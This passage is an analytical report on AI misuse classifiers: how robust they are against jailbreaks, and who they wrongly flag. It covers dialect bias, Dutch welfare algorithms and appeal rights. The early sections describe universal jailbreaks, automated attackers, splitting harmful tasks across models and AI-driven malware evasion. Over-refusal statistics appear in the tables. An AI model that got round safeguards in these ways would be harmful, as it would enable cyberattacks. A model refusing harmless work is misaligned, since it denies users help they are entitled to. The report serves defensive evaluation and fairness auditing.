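| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
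| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One, in the public challenge | None, in 1,700 hours of red-teaming |

Testers made 198,000 attempts in the 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. Finding no universal jailbreak is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that one would be very hard to find. If testers found them at a constant average rate of one per 570 hours, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Ten people working full time would reach 570 hours in about a week and a half.

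This history does not show that the first version lost accuracy over time, because it is not a test of a frozen model. The weaknesses that prompted the new version may have been there from the start. A screen can still become less effective when attackers discover an old weakness, even if its classifier has not changed.

The second version repaired those weaknesses, and there is good evidence that it was also better overall. Anthropic reports better resistance to attack along with fewer refusals and lower costs, so lowering the threshold can't alone explain the improvement. The comparison would be stronger if the same testers had spent equal time attacking both complete systems.

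Anthropic later adapted the design for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and trained the classifiers partly on attacks that its own automated red-teamers generated. It then tested them with an automated attacker that could exchange up to 400 messages with the model and start over after being blocked. The attacker completed 73% of its tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

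Three months later, Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5 in the updated version of this test. It also blocked much less defensive coding work, partly because Anthropic had decided to allow searches for weaknesses in source code. In outside tests, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, another testing company, got useful information for only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. These results are consistent with a maintained system staying resistant over time, but three months is too short a period to be confident of that.

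### OpenAI's repairs from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

Universal jailbreaks have recurred in OpenAI's models. The UK institute found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Before GPT-5.6 was released in July 2026, the institute tested it in several rounds and reported problems, which OpenAI tried to fix. The institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some enabled long tasks such as developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

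Unlike real attackers, these testers could read the exact policy and the monitor's reasoning, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need longer, but potential attackers far outnumber testers and can keep trying for months.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processing on high-end chips in its own search for universal jailbreaks. The strongest attack it found let the model solve 10% of the cybersecurity tasks with all the safeguards on. After OpenAI's repairs, the same attack let it solve none.

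The two results are compatible because OpenAI retested an attack it already knew, while the institute kept looking for new ones. Together they suggest that OpenAI could fix individual jailbreaks but had not made new ones rare. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI did not publish how long the search took in each round, which would have shown whether the fixes made new jailbreaks harder to find.

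GPT-6 Astra, released in September, shows signs of progress. In OpenAI's tests, previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks and systematic variations on them failed to produce a working exploit. New searches found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added safeguards against them. Four private companies attacked Astra with more feedback than ordinary users get and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's account of this red-teaming does not include a repeat of the UK institute's test, so it is unclear whether Astra would have done better against the testers who broke GPT-5.6.

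OpenAI has also published results for five successive models on a set of biology requests. The results cover the models' own refusals, without the monitors that run alongside them in deployment.

| Model | Safe answers to severe requests | Safe answers to dual-use requests | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
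| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.4 on severe requests, but it wrongly refused only about 1% of harmless requests, compared with about 30% for GPT-5.4. This looks more like a changed trade-off than a decay in OpenAI's safeguards. Astra was then safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on both kinds of risky request, while refusing only slightly more harmless ones. These results, too, come from a fixed test.

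### Why decay may be faster or slower than in fraud

AI attackers usually lose less from a failed attempt than card thieves do. A bank that declines a suspicious payment may also cancel the card, and the thief then has to obtain another. A user whose request is refused can rephrase it in seconds. A screen for AI misuse should therefore lose accuracy faster than a fraud screen, unless the provider counts repeated refusals against the account and replacement accounts are expensive.

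Attackers can also automate the work of adapting. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation, which it calls GTG-20006, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. People stepped in mainly to refine the process.

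A new detection used to delay attackers while they rebuilt their tools. Anthropic warns that automation could let attackers adapt faster than defenders can respond. However, GTG-20006 was evading other companies' security products, so the case is not evidence that it had automated attacks on Claude's own screen. Automating those attacks would be riskier, because every attempt passes through the provider's servers and leaves evidence that the provider can use. Still, the group was using Claude to rebuild its software, so Anthropic's safeguards did not stop all of this work before the company disrupted the operation.

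Defenders can also automate the search for weaknesses, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with AI attackers. Defenders have the advantage of seeing inside their own systems, but they have to find and fix many weaknesses, while an attacker may need only one.

The importance of a weakness in the screen depends on how many times the attacker must succeed. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps, and a jailbreak works on each step 90% of the time, independently. The attacker has only about a 0.5% chance of completing all 50 steps without being blocked. If the jailbreak works 99% of the time, that chance rises to about 61%. A small loss of reliability in the screen can therefore make a long attack much more practical.

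The UK institute's early tests of Fable 5 show why this distinction matters. After their first success, its experts spent about two more days extending the jailbreak to multi-step tasks. They sometimes got through several harmful steps but could not reliably complete long tasks. The institute was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. It warned against using these times to compare Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models.

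For some other harms, such as making a weapon, a single answer might give a user enough help, and repairing the screen the next morning would be too late. That failure would barely change average recall over a month. For this kind of misuse, the time to the first serious jailbreak matters more than the speed of repair.

AI providers have an advantage in retraining. A bank may wait months for customers to report a new kind of fraud, but an AI provider can write down what it wants to block and have a model generate training examples. Anthropic did not have to wait for reports from victims to repair Fable 5 in June. But written rules can't anticipate every disguise, so someone has to discover a new method before the provider can train against it.

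Quick retraining can also make a screen block more harmless requests, as the June repair did. Fable 5's original biology safeguards blocked many harmless requests too, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes updates that make the classifier trigger on far fewer of them. Each time a provider relaxes a screen in this way, it needs to check that earlier jailbreaks have not started working again.

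### Moving to another model

Attackers who can't get past one model's safeguards may use another model instead. This can make a screen appear to last longer, because fewer people are trying to break it. Payment fraudsters also look for weaker targets, but they still need a bank or shop that will accept the payment. Some AI models have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them without a provider that could screen their requests or close their account.

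In the case that led to Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic tested eight less capable models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the software flaw. The safeguard did fail, but for that task the failure gave an attacker nothing that other models did not already offer.

Weaker models can't replace stronger ones for every task. If they could, attackers would have little reason to spend days looking for a jailbreak. Almost all the cases in Anthropic's September report involved its less protected models, which may mean that the stronger safeguards on Fable kept attackers away. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that period. Some misuse of Fable 5 may also have gone undetected.

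Attackers can also combine models. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions with Fable 5.1, the testers got a working exploit by splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allowed and having a less capable model supply the crucial harmful steps. Fable 5.1 did not produce a complete exploit by itself in any session. Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve comparable results without Fable 5.1. Repeating the four tasks with only the less capable model would test that claim and show how much Fable 5.1 contributed.

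## Who is wrongly flagged, and what profiling costs them

Red-teaming measures how well a screen stops attackers, but it can't show which innocent users the screen harms. The best-documented harm comes from governments that used risk scores to look for benefit fraud.

### Three Dutch attempts to predict benefit fraud

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and later reclaims anything it overpaid. In 2013, the tax authority began scoring applications for risk with a model trained on past applications, both correct and incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model used several dozen factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The highest-scoring applications went to officials, who could label a parent a fraudster but received no explanation of the score.

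The authority suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected them. It could demand back everything the family had received, easily tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused repayment in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected families from their homes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

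Officials also searched their records by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, so at least 97% of those investigated were not in the alert.

The number of victims is disputed. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation, counts 43,753 recognized victims among 69,577 parents who applied. But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), citing the newspaper NRC, reports that at least 20,000 of those compensated were not victims. The ministry said it could not tell without reassessing every file. It is also unclear how many victims the model selected, since the harsh treatment began years before 2013. The rules applied after a flag did much of the damage, and would have done so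 even if people rather than a model had chosen whom to investigate.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored its 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' opinions. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Some only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

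*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by the journalists Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how they obtained the model and tested one characteristic at a time, by scoring two copies of the city's data that differed only in that characteristic. The model flagged 2.22 times as many people when everyone was listed as speaking poor Dutch as when everyone was listed as speaking it well. It flagged more than five times as many when everyone was listed as a migrant mother as when everyone was listed as a single Dutch man.

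These results show unequal suspicion, but they can't show whether error rates were also unequal, because the city did not release the outcomes of its investigations. The model was also inaccurate overall. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. About 21% of randomly chosen recipients had broken some rule, so if the share was one and a half times as high among the people the model flagged, about two-thirds of them had done nothing wrong. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after finding bias it could not remove.

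Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, which flagged new welfare applications for investigation. None of its 15 inputs recorded gender, nationality or ethnicity. *Researchworthiness*, the official description of the system in the Algorithm Register, lists data on address, housing, income, assets and previous benefits. One employee checked each flag, another investigated, and a third made the decision.

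Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a trial of Smart Check that had no consequences for applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. The city adjusted how much each past case counted in training, which removed most of the bias against migrants. But when the city used the model on real applications for a few months in 2023, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations without making each one much more likely to find a problem, and the city abandoned it.

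A threshold set too low could explain the extra flags, but not why the bias reversed. The Algorithm Register still describes Smart Check as treating almost all groups more equally than staff do, but that description appears to predate the results of the live pilot.

### How a screen can discriminate without knowing who someone is

Smart Check was not given anyone's nationality, but it still produced unequal errors because some of its inputs were correlated with nationality. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an employer who treats grammatical errors as a sign of carelessness. Non-native speakers also make errors because they are still learning the language, so the employer will underrate a careful non-native applicant.

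An intent screen could make similar mistakes with many ordinary signals. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Signal | Why a provider might find it suspicious | Innocent users who share it |
|---|---|---|
| A connection that hides the user's location | Banned users often hide where they are | People in countries that censor the internet |
| A prepaid card | It is harder to trace than a bank card | People without a bank account |
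| Blunt or unusual wording | It resembles earlier malicious requests | People writing in a second language or a dialect |
| Technical terms about poisons or exploits | Attackers need the same knowledge | Toxicologists, nurses and security testers |

A provider can stop using payment details, but it can't remove dialect from a message without rewriting it. Testing the screen on prompts that state the user's race may not reveal bias against a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models described African Americans positively when the prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect suggested it.

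### Whether safety classifiers err more for some languages and dialects

The best-known study of dialect bias, published by Maarten Sap and colleagues in 2019, examined widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech. Models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) notes that annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive if the researchers told them its probable dialect. Part of the bias therefore came from the labels, so a classifier that copied them perfectly would get full marks on a test that used them and still be biased.

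A screen that looks for threats could make similar mistakes about anger. According to *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), one popular emotion classifier detected anger in 25% of non-angry tweets in general American English and in 60% of those in African American English.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) tested filters that check requests to image generators. A model rewrote 4,616 prompts in five English dialects, and the study compared how the filters treated each version. An open-source filter from 2022 flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its rate for Indian English was almost the same as for standard American English, and its rate for Jamaican English was 8.0%.

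OpenAI's moderation service, which other companies can use to check content, had the opposite problem. It caught 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, but 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Depending on the filter, writing in a dialect can therefore make a harmless message more likely to be flagged or a harmful one more likely to be missed.

Kim and colleagues also added random typos to the standard prompts, enough to change a language model's representation of the text about as much as the dialects did. The typos did not have the same effects as the dialects, so the filters were not simply reacting to unfamiliar spelling. Retraining the open-source filter equally on every dialect largely solved the problem. The prompts were artificial. The researchers checked that translation had preserved their meaning, but speakers of these dialects may not write that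 way when they ask for an image.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages in October, using cases in which similar words can be hateful or harmless. For example, an attacker might use a slur as an insult, while a member of the targeted group might use it with affection. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at distinguishing hateful uses from harmless ones. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved.

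Measuring only false positives can hide this failure. A classifier that works poorly in a language may flag almost nothing in it, which keeps false positives low but lets threats through. Sabadin and colleagues also found a system whose false positive rate and miss rate were both highest in the same language.

These tests cover hate speech and image prompts, not the major AI providers' intent screens, which may do better. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models' safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Some developers also train classifiers to avoid the problem. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier whose training data is meant to stop it from treating a non-Latin script as a sign of danger.

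The main figures that providers have published don't show whether some groups are wrongly flagged more often than others. OpenAI breaks down the results for its misuse monitor by subject, not by language. Anthropic's estimate that Constitutional Classifiers++ would refuse 0.05% of queries is an average over all the traffic in its trial, so it could hide a large disparity. If a group sent 1% of the traffic and had 2% of its queries refused, the overall rate would still be 0.05% as long as everyone else's rate was 0.03%.

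### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose a screen has 50% precision and 80% recall in two groups, but 1% of group A and 2% of group B are malicious.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Malicious people | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious people flagged | 800 | 1,600 |
| Innocent people flagged | 800 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 0.8% | 1.6% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet innocent members of group B are twice as likely to receive one. This follows from the definitions. If b is the base rate, R is recall, P is precision and F is the false positive rate, then

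F = [b / (1 − b)] × R × [(1 − P) / P]

If a screen has the same recall and precision for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ unless it makes no false flags or catches nobody.

The provider could instead aim for a false positive rate of 0.8% and recall of 80% in both groups. Precision in group B would then rise to about 67%, while in group A it would remain 50%. Innocent people in the two groups would be equally likely to be flagged, but if the provider banned everyone it flagged, half of the banned users in group A would be innocent, compared with a third in group B.

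Amsterdam's first model shows the same conflict with real data from Lighthouse Reports.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Innocent applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harsher to Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose to equalize the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Reducing one disparity also widened the gap between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other applicants.

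For AI misuse, a more basic problem is that nobody knows the base rate in each group. Recorded rates depend partly on whom the provider has reviewed and whether reviewers judged everyone alike. Suppose reviewers in the example had mistakenly labelled 1,000 innocent members of group B as malicious, so that the true base rate was 1% in both groups. If the screen flagged these people as often as it flagged the real offenders, its true precision in group B would be 25%, and it would flag 2.4% of innocent members, three times the rate in group A. The provider's records would still show 50% precision in both groups.

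A provider therefore can't justify flagging one group more often by its past detections alone. It also can't assume that equal flag rates are fair, since misuse may really be more common in some groups. For bans and police referrals, the false positive rate deserves particular attention because it measures the risk that an innocent user is flagged, but the provider has to estimate it with fresh, independently checked labels.

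### How stricter checks burden honest people

Milli and colleagues study what happens when an institution makes a screen harder to game. In their model, the institution estimates how likely each applicant is to deserve acceptance and accepts those above a threshold. Applicants can spend money or effort to improve their scores. If nobody gamed the system, the most accurate threshold would be 50%. When undeserving applicants start gaming their way past it, the institution can regain accuracy by raising the threshold until many of them decide the money or effort is not worth it.

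Some deserving applicants then have to pay more too. Milli and colleagues call their average cost the social burden:

social burden = average, over deserving applicants, of the lowest cost of reaching the threshold

They prove that if the institution does better against gaming than it would with the original threshold, the social burden must rise. The proof assumes that applicants act in their own best interest and that a higher score always takes more effort or money to reach.

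The burden can also grow faster for some groups. Suppose two honest users each have a trust score of 0.4, and each additional 0.1 costs one of them £10 and the other £30. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the first user's cost of reaching it from £10 to £30, and the second user's from £30 to £90. The gap between them grows from £20 to £60.

A group can also be worse off because its honest members start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A higher threshold would therefore leave a larger share of these Black borrowers than of the white borrowers needing to raise their scores. The researchers had to assume how hard it is to raise a score, so the data show the unequal starting scores but not the actual burden.

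The closest equivalents for AI providers are the identity checks, paid plans and hardware keys that trusted access programmes require. A $20 monthly subscription is 0.5% of a $4,000 monthly income but 10% of a $200 one. A security company can buy hardware keys for its staff, while a student abroad may have to import one. A refugee may lack documents that the verification service accepts, and a researcher who uses a pseudonym to avoid persecution takes a serious risk by revealing a legal name.

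Trusted access still burdens people who can join less than a blanket refusal would, but it doesn't help those who can't. A provider could narrow the gap by lending keys, waiving the subscription for people who can't afford it, or letting universities and professional bodies vouch for applicants.

The theorem compares thresholds applied to the same evidence. Better evidence can help both the provider and its honest users. Anthropic's second generation of classifiers, for example, resisted attacks better and refused fewer harmless requests. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers another remedy, a training method that lets the designer give up some accuracy to reduce the burden on the people being classified.

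### Wrongful bans and appeals in 2026

Three cases from 2026 show how hard it can be to reverse an automated ban. None involved screening for AI misuse, but AI providers face the same problem of giving wrongly flagged users a fair hearing.

In March, Meta flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Instagram and Facebook. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta accused her of fraud and rejected her appeal a week later, telling her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Another user, Athenia Rodney, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents and complained to a regulator, but made no progress until the New York Times intervened.

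Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says its older tools banned the accounts the newspaper asked about. Even if the new tools are more accurate, we can't tell from the 13% figure how many innocent people they ban or how many of those people get their accounts back. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

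A bug at Discord may have caused about 8,200 wrongful bans from May onward, according to *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026). Cases like this may be easier to correct without individual appeals, because once a company finds the fault, it can look for everyone affected and restore their accounts, including those of people who never complained.

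In November, Google suspended a developer's account while he was trying to verify his identity to use its coding tool. Many developers concluded that using Google's AI had put their email and photos at risk. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google blamed its protections against account hijacking and said the error had nothing to do with AI use. The company restored the account within a day, after millions of people had seen his post about the suspension and a Google employee had promised to help. Google also said that it normally responds to AI misuse by warning the user and then disabling only the AI service. This limits the harm of a false flag, because the user keeps their email and the rest of their account.

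In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received about one appeal for every 29 accounts it banned, and reversed about one ban for every nine or ten appeals. That reversal rate doesn't measure how often bans are wrong, because some innocent users probably gave up and some guilty ones may have had their bans reversed. Appeals can still reveal mistakes if someone examines new evidence, such as proof that hackers had control of the account. A classifier similar to the one that flagged the user is likely to repeat the original error if it only rereads the same conversation.

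### Rights to an explanation and an appeal in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives users some protection. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

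A ban that ends someone's livelihood might count as a significant effect, but refusing one answer probably wouldn't. How the rule applies to AI accounts is unsettled. Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily exempt a decision from the rule. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same argument could apply to an AI provider whose reviewers nearly always confirm the screen's result.

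The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms such as social networks, which must give reasons when they suspend an account and offer a free internal complaint process. They can't decide complaints by automated means alone. It is less clear how far these duties cover a private conversation with a chatbot. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. Its list of such systems includes those that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits, but it doesn't mention screens for misuse of an AI service.

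Providers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details of a ban, since listing the signals that triggered it would help attackers avoid detection. But a provider can tell a user which rule they allegedly broke and which conversations were involved without publishing its thresholds. Dutch parents could not defend themselves because officials would not even tell them what was missing from their applications.

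The right to appeal also doesn't make an unpopular system acceptable. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions.

### What a long account history costs and saves

A provider that judges users by their history has to keep information about them. People ask AI models about illnesses, debts, divorces and political views, so a detailed profile can reveal far more than a list of card payments. Employees may misuse it, hackers may steal it, and a court may order the company to hand it over. Errors can also persist. Someone wrongly flagged for writing a violent novel in 2024 might still have a high risk score in 2026, when everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

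Keeping some history can spare legitimate users blunt refusals. Suppose 2% of the people who send a particular security question mean harm, and the provider refuses requests when the probability of harm exceeds 1%. Without further evidence, it would refuse everyone who sends that question. Suppose also that a long record of defensive work is 20 times as common among innocent senders as among malicious ones. For a user with that record, the probability of harm falls to about 0.1%, and the provider can answer.

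Relying on account history disadvantages new users and people who choose not to have their data stored, who would be refused even if they were as honest as someone with a good record. A patient attacker could also build up a good record or steal an account that has one. History should therefore not be the only way to earn trust, and a good record should not be enough to unlock the most dangerous help.

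The provider can get most of the benefit without keeping every conversation. It could store a short record that a user regularly does defensive security work, let the user see and correct it, and delete it after a year without new evidence. Suspicions could expire sooner unless a reviewer had confirmed them. But the provider should keep the passages that triggered a flag until the appeal period ends.

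### An audit for unequal errors

The Dutch cases and the dialect tests suggest a practical way to audit an intent screen:

1. Choose the groups and the acceptable gaps before seeing the results. Groups might include languages, dialects, countries, payment methods and professions. The provider should decide separately for refusals, bans and police referrals, because a gap that is tolerable for a refusal may be intolerable for a ban.

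2. Send matched requests that differ in only one respect. Native speakers should write harmless and harmful versions in each language or dialect. For account-level signals, the auditor can copy the Rotterdam test by changing only the country or payment method in an otherwise identical record. This shows whether the signal itself changes the score, without requiring the provider to record anyone's race.

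3. Test enough cases. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false positive rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%, an auditor needs roughly 47,000 harmless conversations from each group. A few hundred could reveal only enormous differences.

4. Sample real traffic at random within each group, including conversations that the screen did not flag. Reviewers who know the language should judge them without seeing the screen's verdict. The audit should report false positives, precision and recall together, with margins of error. For rare misuse, the recall estimate will have to come mainly from staged attacks.

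5. Follow wrongly flagged people through to the end. The provider should measure how many received a notice, how many appealed, how long they waited and what they lost. Silent penalties, such as OpenAI's unannounced switch of some developers to a weaker coding model, need their own check.

6. Let outsiders verify the results. Amsterdam ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on its own computers and returned only totals, which protected applicants' privacy. The method requires trust, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own figures. An AI provider could reduce that problem by preserving the exact model and test data, and by letting an auditor watch the tests run.

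7. Repeat the audit in live use and after every major change to the screen. Smart Check passed its test on past applications, and its new biases appeared only when the city used it on real ones. If a gap exceeds the limit, the provider should suspend the penalty for the affected group while it looks for the cause, and reopen earlier cases that may have had the same fault.
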